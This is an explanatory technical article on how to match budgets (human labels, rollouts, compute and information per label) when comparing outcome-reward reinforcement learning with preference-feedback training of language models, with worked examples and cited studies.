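# Matching budgets when comparing outcome-reward training with preference-feedback training

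## What do outcome rewards and preference feedback each consume?

A large language model learns most of what it knows in pre-training, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. Developers then adjust its behaviour in post-training, much of which is now reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, something scores it, and an optimizer changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because it acts as a rule for producing answers from prompts.

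The score can come from an *outcome reward* or from *preference feedback*. An outcome reward is based on checking the result of a finished answer, for instance against the known solution to a maths problem. When a program can do the checking, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Preference feedback is a judgment about which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. Training on these judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although another AI model can replace the human judge.

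RLHF came first, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gave it its classic form. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, then added RLVR as a final stage after preference tuning. According to Srivastava and Aggarwal's *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), RLHF still dominates alignment work, while RLVR significantly improves stepwise reasoning. Many models go through both. Finding out which signal teaches a model more requires comparing them, but the two consume such different things that "the same budget" has no obvious meaning.

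### From a maths problem to an update

Training on outcome rewards starts with a problem whose answer is known. The policy samples several complete answers, called *rollouts*, and a *verifier* checks whether each one succeeded. In Lambert's example from *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, the model sums the primes below 20 and puts its final answer in a box. A short text-matching rule extracts the number, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77. For code, the verifier runs unit tests. The optimizer then makes the successful rollouts more likely, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes over the same problems.

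What this maximizes is expected correctness. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write it as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{(y,z)\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \, \mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, π_θ for the policy, x for a prompt, z for the reasoning the model writes before its final answer y, and y* for the reference answer. The last symbol in the formula equals 1 when y matches y* and 0 otherwise.

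An objective is not yet a training method. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for each prompt and gives rollout i the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where r_i is the reward of rollout i. A positive advantage raises the probability of that rollout's tokens and a negative one lowers it. Suppose two rollouts out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing, though it has used up eight rollouts and eight verifier calls. This is no rare event. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging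 Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, report skipping roughly half of their maths samples in each batch.

GRPO is a simplified version of proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO limits how far one update can move the policy by clipping the ratio between new and old token probabilities. It also trains a second network, the value model, which is usually about as large as the policy and predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO keeps the clipping but replaces the value model with the group's average reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes a test on maths problems in which PPO nearly matched GRPO, but only after careful tuning of one setting.

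### From a comparison to an update

Preference training starts with people judging answers. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking K answers yields K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36. OpenAI collected rankings on 33,000 prompts and used them to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. OpenAI then used PPO to train the policy on 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

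The objective in this case is the expected reward-model score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The reward model is r_φ, the starting or *reference* model is π_ref, D_KL measures how far the two models' answer distributions lie apart, and β sets the price of that distance. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from. Push the policy too far and it finds answers that score well and are bad. DeepSeek's engineers met this problem, and used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their second reinforcement stage. (GRPO usually carries the same penalty, often with a small β, so the penalty does not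 by itself mark out preference training.)

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalized objective has a known best policy, in which the reward of an answer equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to one prompt share that term, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

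$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The preferred answer is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The ratio ρ(y) compares how likely the policy is to write answer y with how likely the reference model is to write it. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, and has the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The policy doesn't generate any answers during training. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that DPO removes the reward model, the rollouts and the value model, but the policy can no longer explore by trying new answers.

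### Signal and optimizer are separate choices

Comparing RLVR with DPO changes both the training algorithm and the source of feedback, so it does not isolate the effect of using outcome rewards instead of preferences. GRPO needs only a number for each rollout, which a reward model can supply. DPO needs only a better and a worse answer, and a verifier can supply these by pairing a correct rollout with an incorrect one. Bhaskar and colleagues ran DPO, PPO and GRPO on the same preference-trained reward model. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) combines rewards on fresh rollouts with stored preference pairs in a single loss. Using a reward model does not necessarily mean using preference feedback, since the one in DeepSeekMath learned from judgments of whether answers were correct.

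Lanchantin and colleagues show how much this confusion can matter. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths with the same verifier throughout, and varied the optimizer and how often they sampled new answers. Answers are sampled once before training in *offline* training, and from the current policy at every step in *online* training.

| Training on the same correctness signal | Accuracy on Math500 (%) |
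|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 |

Online DPO and GRPO differ by less than the standard error of about 1.2 points. Offline DPO trails GRPO by 4.4 points, although both learned from identical verdicts. If a comparison of GRPO trained on correctness with ordinary offline DPO trained on human preferences found a gap of that size, we could not attribute any of the gap to the training signal. These results come from one model and one family of problems, so the exact gap will not carry over to other settings, but such comparisons will still confound the training signal with the difference between online and offline training.

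Two theoretical results help explain why the optimizers can end up so close. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, GRPO and DPO both push the policy along the same differences between good and bad answers, and differ only in how much weight they give each one. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) proves that the two are not equivalent, because in GRPO the weight on a pair depends on the rest of the group. In its example, two answers with rewards 1.0 and 0.6 have advantages 2.0 apart when they form a group alone, but only about 0.9 apart when two worse answers join them. This is compatible with the first result, which allows the weights to differ. Group size therefore affects how GRPO learns as well as its budget.

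### The resource ledger

A *resource ledger* lists everything each arm of a comparison used. The entries below give the usual amount of each resource in the three most common pipelines.

| Resource | Outcome reward, GRPO | Preferences, reward model and PPO | Preferences, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Small: one reference answer or test suite per problem, reusable | Large: many comparisons | Large: many comparisons |
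| Answers sampled before training | Zero, or some for filtering problems | Two or more per labelled prompt | Two or more per labelled prompt |
| Rollouts during training | Large | Large | Zero |
| Verifier or reward-model calls | Large in number, usually cheap | Large in number, each a pass through a network | Zero |
| Gradient steps | Policy only | Policy, value model and reward model | Policy only |
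| Compute | Large, often mostly generation | Large | Small |
| Money | Mostly compute | Labels and compute | Mostly labels |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards alone, trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions with 16 rollouts each. That comes to about 5.3 million rollouts, all of which had to be scored. Scoring can take very little time. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), computing rewards for 150 steps took 0.003 hours, or about eleven seconds, while generating the answers took roughly an hour. Scoring code can take longer. DeepSeek's engineers describe rule-based checking, which includes running programs, as slow enough that they overlap it with other work to hide the delay.

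*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the compute used in each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO took 286 GPU-hours and RLVR took 9,760, half on the GPUs that generated rollouts and half on those that updated the policy. The ratio of 34 to 1 somewhat overstates the difference, because it leaves out the compute used to generate the answers in DPO's pairs, which the paper counts separately under data generation. A zero in the rollout row often means that the sampling was done earlier and counted elsewhere.

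Failed and exploratory runs are also easy to leave out of a compute budget. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a single sweep over DPO learning rates that took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs on each job. Across the whole project, Morrison and colleagues attribute 97% of DPO compute and 91–93% of reinforcement-learning compute to development, so counting only the final runs omits more than 90% of the compute for each method.

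DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs labeled by another of its models, not by people. That model judged each pair four times, and the engineers kept only pairs with a clear winner. The label row should therefore list zero human comparisons and at least 264,000 calls to a judging model.

### A running example

Suppose two experimental arms each train an 8-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with all numbers invented for illustration. One arm trains on outcome rewards with GRPO for 300 steps, with 8 new problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem. The other trains with offline DPO on 10,000 human comparisons, each between two freshly sampled solutions.

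| Resource (illustrative) | Outcome-reward arm | Preference arm |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 2,400 reference answers | 10,000 comparisons |
| Answers sampled before training | 0 | 20,000 |
| Rollouts during training | 19,200 | 0 |
| Verifier or reward-model calls | 19,200 | 0 |
| Gradient steps | 300 | 10,000 ÷ batch size, per pass |
| Compute | open | open |
| Money | open | open |

Calculating how much compute each method uses requires specifying the answer length and the hardware, and calculating the cost in dollars also requires specifying wages and GPU prices.

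These arms use nearly the same number of sampled answers, 19,200 in the outcome arm and 20,000 in the preference arm, but the preference arm has more than four times as many labels. Giving the outcome arm 10,000 problems would equalize the labels, but at the same settings it would then run for 1,250 steps and generate 80,000 rollouts, four times as many answers as in the preference arm. Cutting the preference arm to 2,400 comparisons would also equalize the labels, but it would leave that arm with only 4,800 answers, compared with 19,200 in the outcome arm.

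The two arms can match on both labels and answers only if GRPO's group size is two, because each comparison here covers two answers, while each reference answer is used to grade a whole group. GRPO will run with groups of two, but on a problem the model solves half the time, both rollouts get the same verdict in half of all groups, and those groups provide no training signal. With groups of eight on the same problem, all the rollouts get the same verdict less than 1% of the time. Switching the preference arm to online training doesn't solve the problem either, because people cannot compare fresh answers at every step. The arm would need a reward model, which adds thousands of scoring calls and a second network to train.

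## How can human labels be counted on one scale?

The preference arm of the running example has 10,000 human labels and the outcome-reward arm has 2,400, but the two kinds of label take different work. A person making a comparison reads a problem and two solutions and picks one, while a person producing a reference answer has to solve the problem and may have to write the problem first. Preference datasets sometimes hold *ratings* instead, which score one answer at a time on a fixed scale. An outcome-reward label can also be a test suite or a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge (usually another model) checks one by one.

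Even among comparisons, the time per label can differ by a factor of ten. Evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how individuals judge chatbot answers, took under a minute per judgment. Contractors who compared answers for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that looked things up in a browser, took about ten minutes.

Rubrics and test suites take far longer. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *ResearchRubrics* more than 2,800 hours of human work on 101 research prompts and their 2,593 rubric criteria, or about 28 hours per prompt. For each prompt, one expert wrote a draft, a second criticized it, and a third did a final review. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) took at least 1,000 hours for 130 web-search tasks, each with its own judging script, or nearly eight hours per task. In *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which simulates office work, some of the harder tasks took more than ten hours each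 to design, build and verify. All three are benchmarks, and people probably take more care over a test than over training data, so these figures are likely high for training.

### Items, readings and minutes

Three scales are in use or easy to apply. The last column of the table shows which arm benefits when an experimenter holds that scale equal.

| Scale | One comparison | One rating | One reference answer | Arm it favours |
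|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1 | 1 | 1 | The arm whose labels take the most work each |
| Answers a person must read or work out | 2 | 1 | 1 | The arm whose people do slow work on each answer, such as solving |
| Minutes of human time | Measured | Measured | Measured | The arm that uses scarcer and better-trained people |

Items are the easiest unit to count, since nearly every dataset comes with a label count. But if both arms get the same number of items, an arm with ten-hour test suites would get 600 times the human effort of an arm with one-minute comparisons.

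In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) show how the same number of items can require different numbers of readings. Their method, R4, learns a reward function from ratings of how a simulated robot moves, and they tested it against an older rating method and three preference methods. Every method had the same feedback budget, which counted trajectories (recorded stretches of behaviour) for the rating methods and pairs of trajectories for the preference methods. The preference methods therefore required watching twice as many trajectories, as the paper notes. With a budget of 1,000, that would mean watching 2,000 trajectories instead of 1,000.

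R4 ended with higher returns than every other method in four of six environments. The preference methods had twice as much viewing, so the extra viewing can't explain R4's result, though it could have explained a win for a preference method. However, a program produced all of this feedback from the true reward, so no person spent time giving it. The ratings also had more than a dozen levels early in training, and such a fine rating can carry more information than a choice between two options.

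Counting readings assumes that judging two answers takes twice as long as judging one. Studies that timed people disagree about this:

- In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 participants watched clips of simulated robots and gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 preferences. A preference took 62% more time, which is well short of double.
- In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparing paintings took 10.7 seconds and rating one took 27.3. The saving in total time shrank from 61% to 21% once the researchers collected enough comparisons to match the performance of the ratings.
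- In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants showed no significant difference, although comparing captions involved about twice as much reading.

These findings are consistent if examining an item and deciding on a label take separate amounts of time. A viewer has to watch a clip through, and comparing a pair means watching two. A painting takes only a glance, so most of the rating time probably goes into settling on a number. Worked solutions to maths problems are more like the clips, so comparing two should take longer than rating one. This is a guess from small studies in other media, and a team can easily replace it with measurements by logging its own annotators' times.

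Minutes are the best of the three scales because they apply to every kind of label, but the number of labels people can give per minute depends on their tools. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time when they could compare groups of behaviours instead of single pairs, and their error rate fell slightly, from 12.8% to 10.8%. Matching minutes would therefore put an arm at a disadvantage if its interface were clumsier.

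The time per label also depends on what else the annotators have to do. The evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* needed about six minutes per item when they also explained their reasoning aloud. Counting hours treats a mathematician's time the same as a casual worker's, and only wages can capture the difference.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, aimed to compare ratings with preferences when "adequately matched for data", by which they meant three things. Both kinds of label must cover identical prompts and answers. People must have given each kind of label in the form the model will use, because preferences computed from ratings had trained poor reward models in early experiments. And the labels must be good enough that noise doesn't hide any difference between the formats.

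Annotators saw a prompt with two answers. They rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which answer was better and by how much, and explained their choice in writing. Both formats therefore drew on the same reading, but each pair yielded two helpfulness ratings and only one preference. Kharyal and colleagues instead kept the number of items equal and let the reading differ.

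The researchers trained reward models on each format and scored them on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers.

| Reward model trained on | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, direction and strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences with strength | 93.7 |

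The two formats perform almost equally well on the same material. The preference model only caught up when its loss used how strongly people preferred the winner, so recording only "A beats B" discards work the annotator has already done. The formats also seem to capture somewhat different things. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. The study doesn't show which format is faster, since the same people gave both kinds of label in one task.

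The dataset also shows that a label count can leave out much of the human work, which is best counted before filtering. Its published size is 7,118 preference pairs. Three to five people judged nearly every pair, and the researchers then dropped 10% of tasks because the judges disagreed too widely and another 22% because the average was near a tie. These figures imply about 10,000 original tasks and somewhere between 30,000 and 50,000 individual judgments. In a smaller human study by Kharyal and colleagues, participants rated 159 clips of one robot, of which a random 100 were used for training.

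### One ranking, many pairs

A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the 33,000 rankings used to train InstructGPT's reward model contain between 198,000 comparisons, if each ranking has four answers, and almost 1.2 million, if each has nine. The number of labels therefore depends on whether each ranking or each comparison counts as one label.

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Judging each pair separately would take 72 readings, while ranking the answers takes nine. The 36 pairs are also not independent judgments. If the annotator puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C, so eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. A single misread answer can also corrupt all eight pairs that contain it.

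OpenAI's researchers ran into this dependence in training. As they report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because each answer could drive up to K−1 separate updates. They fixed it by keeping all pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

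The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that without it, prompts with more answers would dominate the loss because they generate more pairs. The loss therefore already treats a ranking as one unit, and a resource ledger can do the same by recording each ranking once, along with the number of answers read (K) and the minutes spent. The number of pairs describes the training data but is a poor measure of the human work.

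One annotation task can also yield many training pairs without any ranking. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to compare two long answers, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, and each rewrite gave a new training pair, for an average of 10.4 pairs per task. Human time rose by 9% while the number of pairs rose by a factor of ten, so counting pairs would greatly overstate the added human effort.

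### Hidden labels

Some of the human work that shapes an arm's training signal took place before the experiment began, so nobody lists it. These *hidden labels* enter an experiment in several ways.

Human labels are easy to miss when a team downloads a reward model. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or off-the-shelf reward models instead of human data. A team that downloads a reward model built on HelpSteer2-Preference can truthfully report collecting no labels, even though its policy learns from tens of thousands of human judgments.

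Reference answers also take human work to produce. *MegaScience* (2025) includes 650,000 university-level questions with reference answers drawn from textbooks, and suggests using the answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. No annotator wrote them for that purpose, but the textbook authors had to work them out.

An AI judge is the hardest case because its developer trained it on human feedback and usually doesn't publish how much. Training a model on the judge's feedback also passes on the judge's preferences. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with a rival whose training data seems to have included GPT-4's judgments. The two scored within 2.2 points of each other on test questions where humans had chosen the right answer, but the rival led by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had chosen it. Hidden labels can therefore inflate an arm's score if the final evaluation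 uses a related judge.

A workable rule is to count a hidden label toward an arm's total if it shaped that arm's training signal and the other arm did not benefit from it. Labels used to train a shared starting model affect both arms, so they can be left out. Each arm then needs two totals. One counts only newly collected labels, which is what matters to a team deciding whom to hire. The other also includes the hidden labels, and any claim about how much human judgment a signal needs should use it.

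An experiment that draws 2,400 answers from a collection of 650,000 uses 2,400 labels, because the others don't affect the training signal. For a reward model, however, all the comparisons it was trained on count, because each one affects every score it gives. Dividing them among everyone who has downloaded the model would make the budget depend on the number of downloads. For an AI judge, the label count should be listed as "unknown", together with the judge's name and the number of calls. Most importantly, the same rules have to apply to both arms. Counting the labels behind one arm's downloaded reward model but not the textbook answers used by the other would bias the comparison in favor of the second arm.

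### Labels per rollout

A reference answer can grade any number of rollouts. In the running example, 2,400 reference answers grade 19,200 rollouts in one pass, or one label for every eight rollouts. After ten passes over the same problems, the ratio would be one for every 80. A reward model can also score any number of rollouts. If the preference arm trained one on its 10,000 comparisons and used it to score 192,000 rollouts, there would be one label for about every 19.

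In both cases, the number of labels per rollout falls as training continues, so a low ratio mostly reflects how long the optimizer ran and is not evidence that a signal is label-efficient. The quantity to match is the total number of labels or, better, the total human time. Offline DPO can reuse its comparisons only by training on them again.

Reuse also has limits, which differ between the signals. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, so developers collect more labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, and Lambert's working assumption is that preference data should come from the model family being trained. A reference answer stays correct whichever model is answering, but it stops being useful once the policy solves the problem every time.

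Reusable answers give outcome rewards an advantage that does not show up in a single training run. A lab that trains five models in succession can use the same 2,400 answers for all of them, as long as the problems stay hard enough, but it may want fresh preference comparisons for each model. An experimenter who wants to make a claim about a whole development programme would have to count labels across all five runs.

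### Choosing what to label

A fixed number of human labels is also more useful when the examples to label are chosen well. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first have GPT-4o label a whole preference dataset. They train a reward model on those labels and rank the pairs by how strongly the model agrees with each label. Humans then relabel pairs near the bottom of the ranking, which GPT-4o most likely got wrong. They train the next reward model on the top-ranked pairs and the human corrections, including each correction several times to give it more weight, and then repeat the cycle.

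On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an AI assistant, human labels for 6% of the data raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. The researchers then used DPO to train policies on the resulting labels and measured how often each policy's answers beat those of a model without preference training:

| Source of labels (HH-RLHF) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o, with 6% random human labels | 52.5 |
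| GPT-4o, with 6% targeted human labels | 58.1 |
| Human labels throughout | 55.7 |

The second and third rows use the same number of human labels, so the 5.6-point difference between them comes from selection. This difference is larger than the gap between random selection and labelling everything by hand. Targeted selection also beats full human labelling, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their filtering, which removes noisy pairs. Human effort probably falls by less than 94%, however, because the targeted pairs are chosen to be difficult and people are likely to take longer over them. GPT-4o's labels should also be counted, as calls to a judge whose training used an unknown number of human labels.

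Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, select pairs before anyone has labelled anything. Since sampling answers is cheap and human judgment is expensive, they generate a large pool of answers and ask which pairs would teach the policy most. For DPO they prove, under assumptions that real language models meet only approximately, that with enough labels the shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

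$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi_n) \;\le\; \frac{C}{n}\,\operatorname{tr}\!\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

with high probability. Here J is the penalized objective of preference training, n is the number of labels and C is a constant. The matrix Σ_D describes how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction in which the model's parameters could change, and the dagger marks a form of inverse, so neglected directions make the expression large. The matrix I gives more weight to directions that alter the policy's behaviour more. A lower bound of the same form holds for any method of learning from those labels. Up to constants, then, choosing pairs that halve the trace is worth as much as doubling the number of labels.

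Han and colleagues tested the method on film reviews with 175 labels, and on HH-RLHF with 80,400 and 96,480. The method beat an arbitrary choice of pairs each time, but it kept the number of labels low partly by sampling more answers. In one of the film-review tests, it chose 175 pairs from 1,000 prompts with two answers each, so it needed 2,000 sampled answers, while arbitrary selection would need 350.

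If researchers select which items to label in only one arm, they confound the training signal with the selection method. They can select problems for the outcome arm too. For each candidate problem, they can sample a few of the model's answers and write a reference answer only if those answers disagree, since the model learns nothing from problems it always gets right.

A fair design lets both arms or neither select from a pool of candidates, and it records the extra sampling. The arms can use different selection rules, but they need pools of similar size and similar effort spent on tuning the rules. When Kharyal and colleagues gave the competing methods R4's schedule for requesting feedback, those methods did no better and sometimes worse, so in the main results each method uses its own schedule.

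### The label line of the running example

We assume that comparing two maths solutions takes 2 minutes and that producing a reference answer takes 10, including writing the problem and checking the result. We also assume that one person produces each label, that neither arm uses selection, and that there are no hidden labels.

| Scale (illustrative) | Outcome-reward arm | Preference arm |
|---|---|---|
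| Items | 2,400 reference answers | 10,000 comparisons |
| Solutions read or worked out | 2,400 | 20,000 |
| Minutes per item | 10 | 2 |
| Human hours | 400 | 333 |

The preference arm has more than eight times as many solutions to read, yet it takes 67 fewer hours. This result depends on the assumed times, and the preference arm would take longer if a reference answer took less than 8 minutes and 20 seconds, which is quite possible. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), 14 people racing against the clock averaged about four grade-school problems each in 15 minutes. At that pace, the 2,400 answers would take 147 hours, although these people only had to solve existing problems, not write or check them.

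The time needed for the comparisons is just as uncertain. They would take 156 hours at the pace of the evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* and 1,164 hours at the pace of the annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Having three people judge each pair, as is common, would triple any of these figures.

Under the original assumptions, cutting the outcome arm to 2,000 problems would match the arms on human time, at 333 hours each. At the same settings, the outcome arm would then run for 250 steps and sample 16,000 rollouts, against 20,000 sampled answers in the preference arm. Alternatively, the preference arm could grow to 12,000 comparisons, which would match the arms at 400 hours each, with 24,000 sampled answers against 19,200 in the outcome arm. Either way, the preference arm would sample 25% more answers than the outcome arm, whereas the two nearly matched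 in the original example.

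## How much does one comparison teach, next to one verdict of right or wrong?

Even if both arms of the running example get the same number of human hours, the policy may still learn more, or less, from an hour of comparing solutions than from an hour of writing reference answers. Information theory gives a way to compare the labels themselves, by measuring the information they carry in *bits*. A label carries one bit if it settles a question with two equally likely answers, and less if one answer was more likely than the other.

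### Bits in a label

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the verdict on one rollout carries at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This comes to 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.81 at 25%, 0.29 at 5% and 0.08 at 1%. The curve is symmetric, so a problem that the policy solves 95% of the time also yields 0.29 bit per verdict. At 0% or 100% the verdict carries nothing, just as a GRPO group with identical verdicts gives no gradient.

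A comparison also has two possible results, so it too carries at most 1 bit, and the policy has to write two answers to get it. People also make mistakes. Suppose two annotators agree 63% of the time, a published figure whose source belongs with the evidence on costs. If each picks the better answer with probability q, and they err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

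$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.63 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{2(0.63)-1}\right) \approx 0.755$$

Each annotator is right about 75.5% of the time, and one comparison carries 1 − H(0.755), or about 0.2 bit.

This calculation assumes that one answer in every pair is better, that either answer is equally likely to be the better one, and that both annotators err independently and at the same rate on every pair. Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. If a confident tone misleads both annotators on the same pair, they agree on the wrong answer, and their accuracy is below 75.5%. Difficulty may also vary between pairs. Suppose 26% of pairs have an obvious winner that everyone picks, and people choose at random on the rest. Agreement is again 63%, but the average comparison now carries 0.26 bit if the learner can tell which pairs are obvious, and only 0.05 bit if it can't.

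A verdict from a perfect verifier carries less than 0.2 bit only when the success rate is under about 3% or over 97%. Comparisons have an advantage at those extremes, because a person can still say which of two wrong solutions came closer, even though both score zero. Verifiers make mistakes too, but a small error rate lowers the limit on information per verdict only a little. If 2% of verdicts are wrong, the limit falls from 1 bit to 0.86 at a success rate of 50%, and from 0.29 to 0.22 at 5%.

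Multiplying these figures by the number of labels would overstate the limit for the outcome arm, because its verdicts overlap. Eight rollouts on one problem share a single reference answer. Even if they end in eight different results, the verdicts can only show which one is correct, or that none is. With nine possibilities, the group carries at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, rather than eight bits. The table applies these limits to the two arms before their hours are matched, with 400 hours of human work for the 2,400 reference answers and 333 for the 10,000 comparisons.

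| Upper limit on information (illustrative) | Outcome-reward arm | Preference arm |
|---|---|---|
| Total bits | 7,600 | 2,000 |
| Bits per human label | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Bits per sampled answer | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Bits per human hour | 19 | 6 |

The table favors the outcome arm because it assumes a perfect verifier and the most informative possible spread of results, while it lowers the preference arm's figure to account for annotator errors. With perfectly reliable annotators, the preference arm would have up to 10,000 bits and the higher total.

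These are upper limits on what a label could reveal to an ideal learner, and they don't measure useful learning. Once a verifier has marked one rollout correct, a learner with a perfect memory knows the reference answer, and further verdicts on that problem add no information. Developers still train on the same problems many times because a real policy needs practice to solve them reliably. A comparison can also carry a full bit of information about something worthless, such as which of two correct solutions has the longer sentences.

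### Few bits and many tokens

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford used this kind of counting to argue that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to teach a model. Ord estimates that each token in pre-training provides at most 16 bits early on and about 3 for most of the run, while a verdict provides at most one bit per finished answer. Reasoning models were already writing more than 10,000 tokens on a hard maths problem, and Ord guesses that long software tasks take a million, so reinforcement learning provides less than one bit per 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens. Ord estimates that it provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training does.

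The argument is about reinforcement learning as a whole, so it doesn't favour preferences over outcome rewards. A comparison of two 10,000-token answers gives at most one bit for 20,000 tokens. Length can easily matter more than the kind of label. If a comparison of two 500-token chat replies gives 0.2 bit, that is twice as much per token as a verdict on a 10,000-token solution that gives the maximum of one bit.

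*bits per sample*, a blog post on the same question, adds that the success rate is also usually too low for a verdict to convey much. If a model gives the right one-word answer with probability p = 1/100,000, showing it that answer conveys −log₂ p, or about 17 bits, while a verdict on its guess conveys about 0.0002 bits. The post assumes that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of compute, in which case verdicts are informative only in a short stretch at the end of training.

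Some experimental evidence supports the low bit count. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the network instead of all its weights. On maths problems with correctness rewards, the smallest add-on for an 8-billion-parameter model, which had 3 million parameters, learned as well as full training. In supervised training on large datasets, small add-ons ran out of capacity and fell behind.

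According to Thinking Machines, a policy-gradient update is a direction multiplied by the advantage. The policy and its rollout determine the direction, so the reward can affect the update only through the advantage, which is a single number. At one bit per rollout, a run with about 10,000 problems and 32 rollouts each supplies at most 320,000 bits, a tenth of the number of parameters. The shared reference answers lower that limit to about 50,000 bits. An algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could extract more from each rollout.

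*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning receives few bits of information, but argues that it works well because all of those bits concern success at the task, whereas most bits in pre-training concern incidental details of wording. According to the post, a policy can go from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well, even though that method has a training signal on every token. If this holds generally, it is strong evidence against treating bits as a measure of learning, but the post gives no figures and describes its explanation as speculative.

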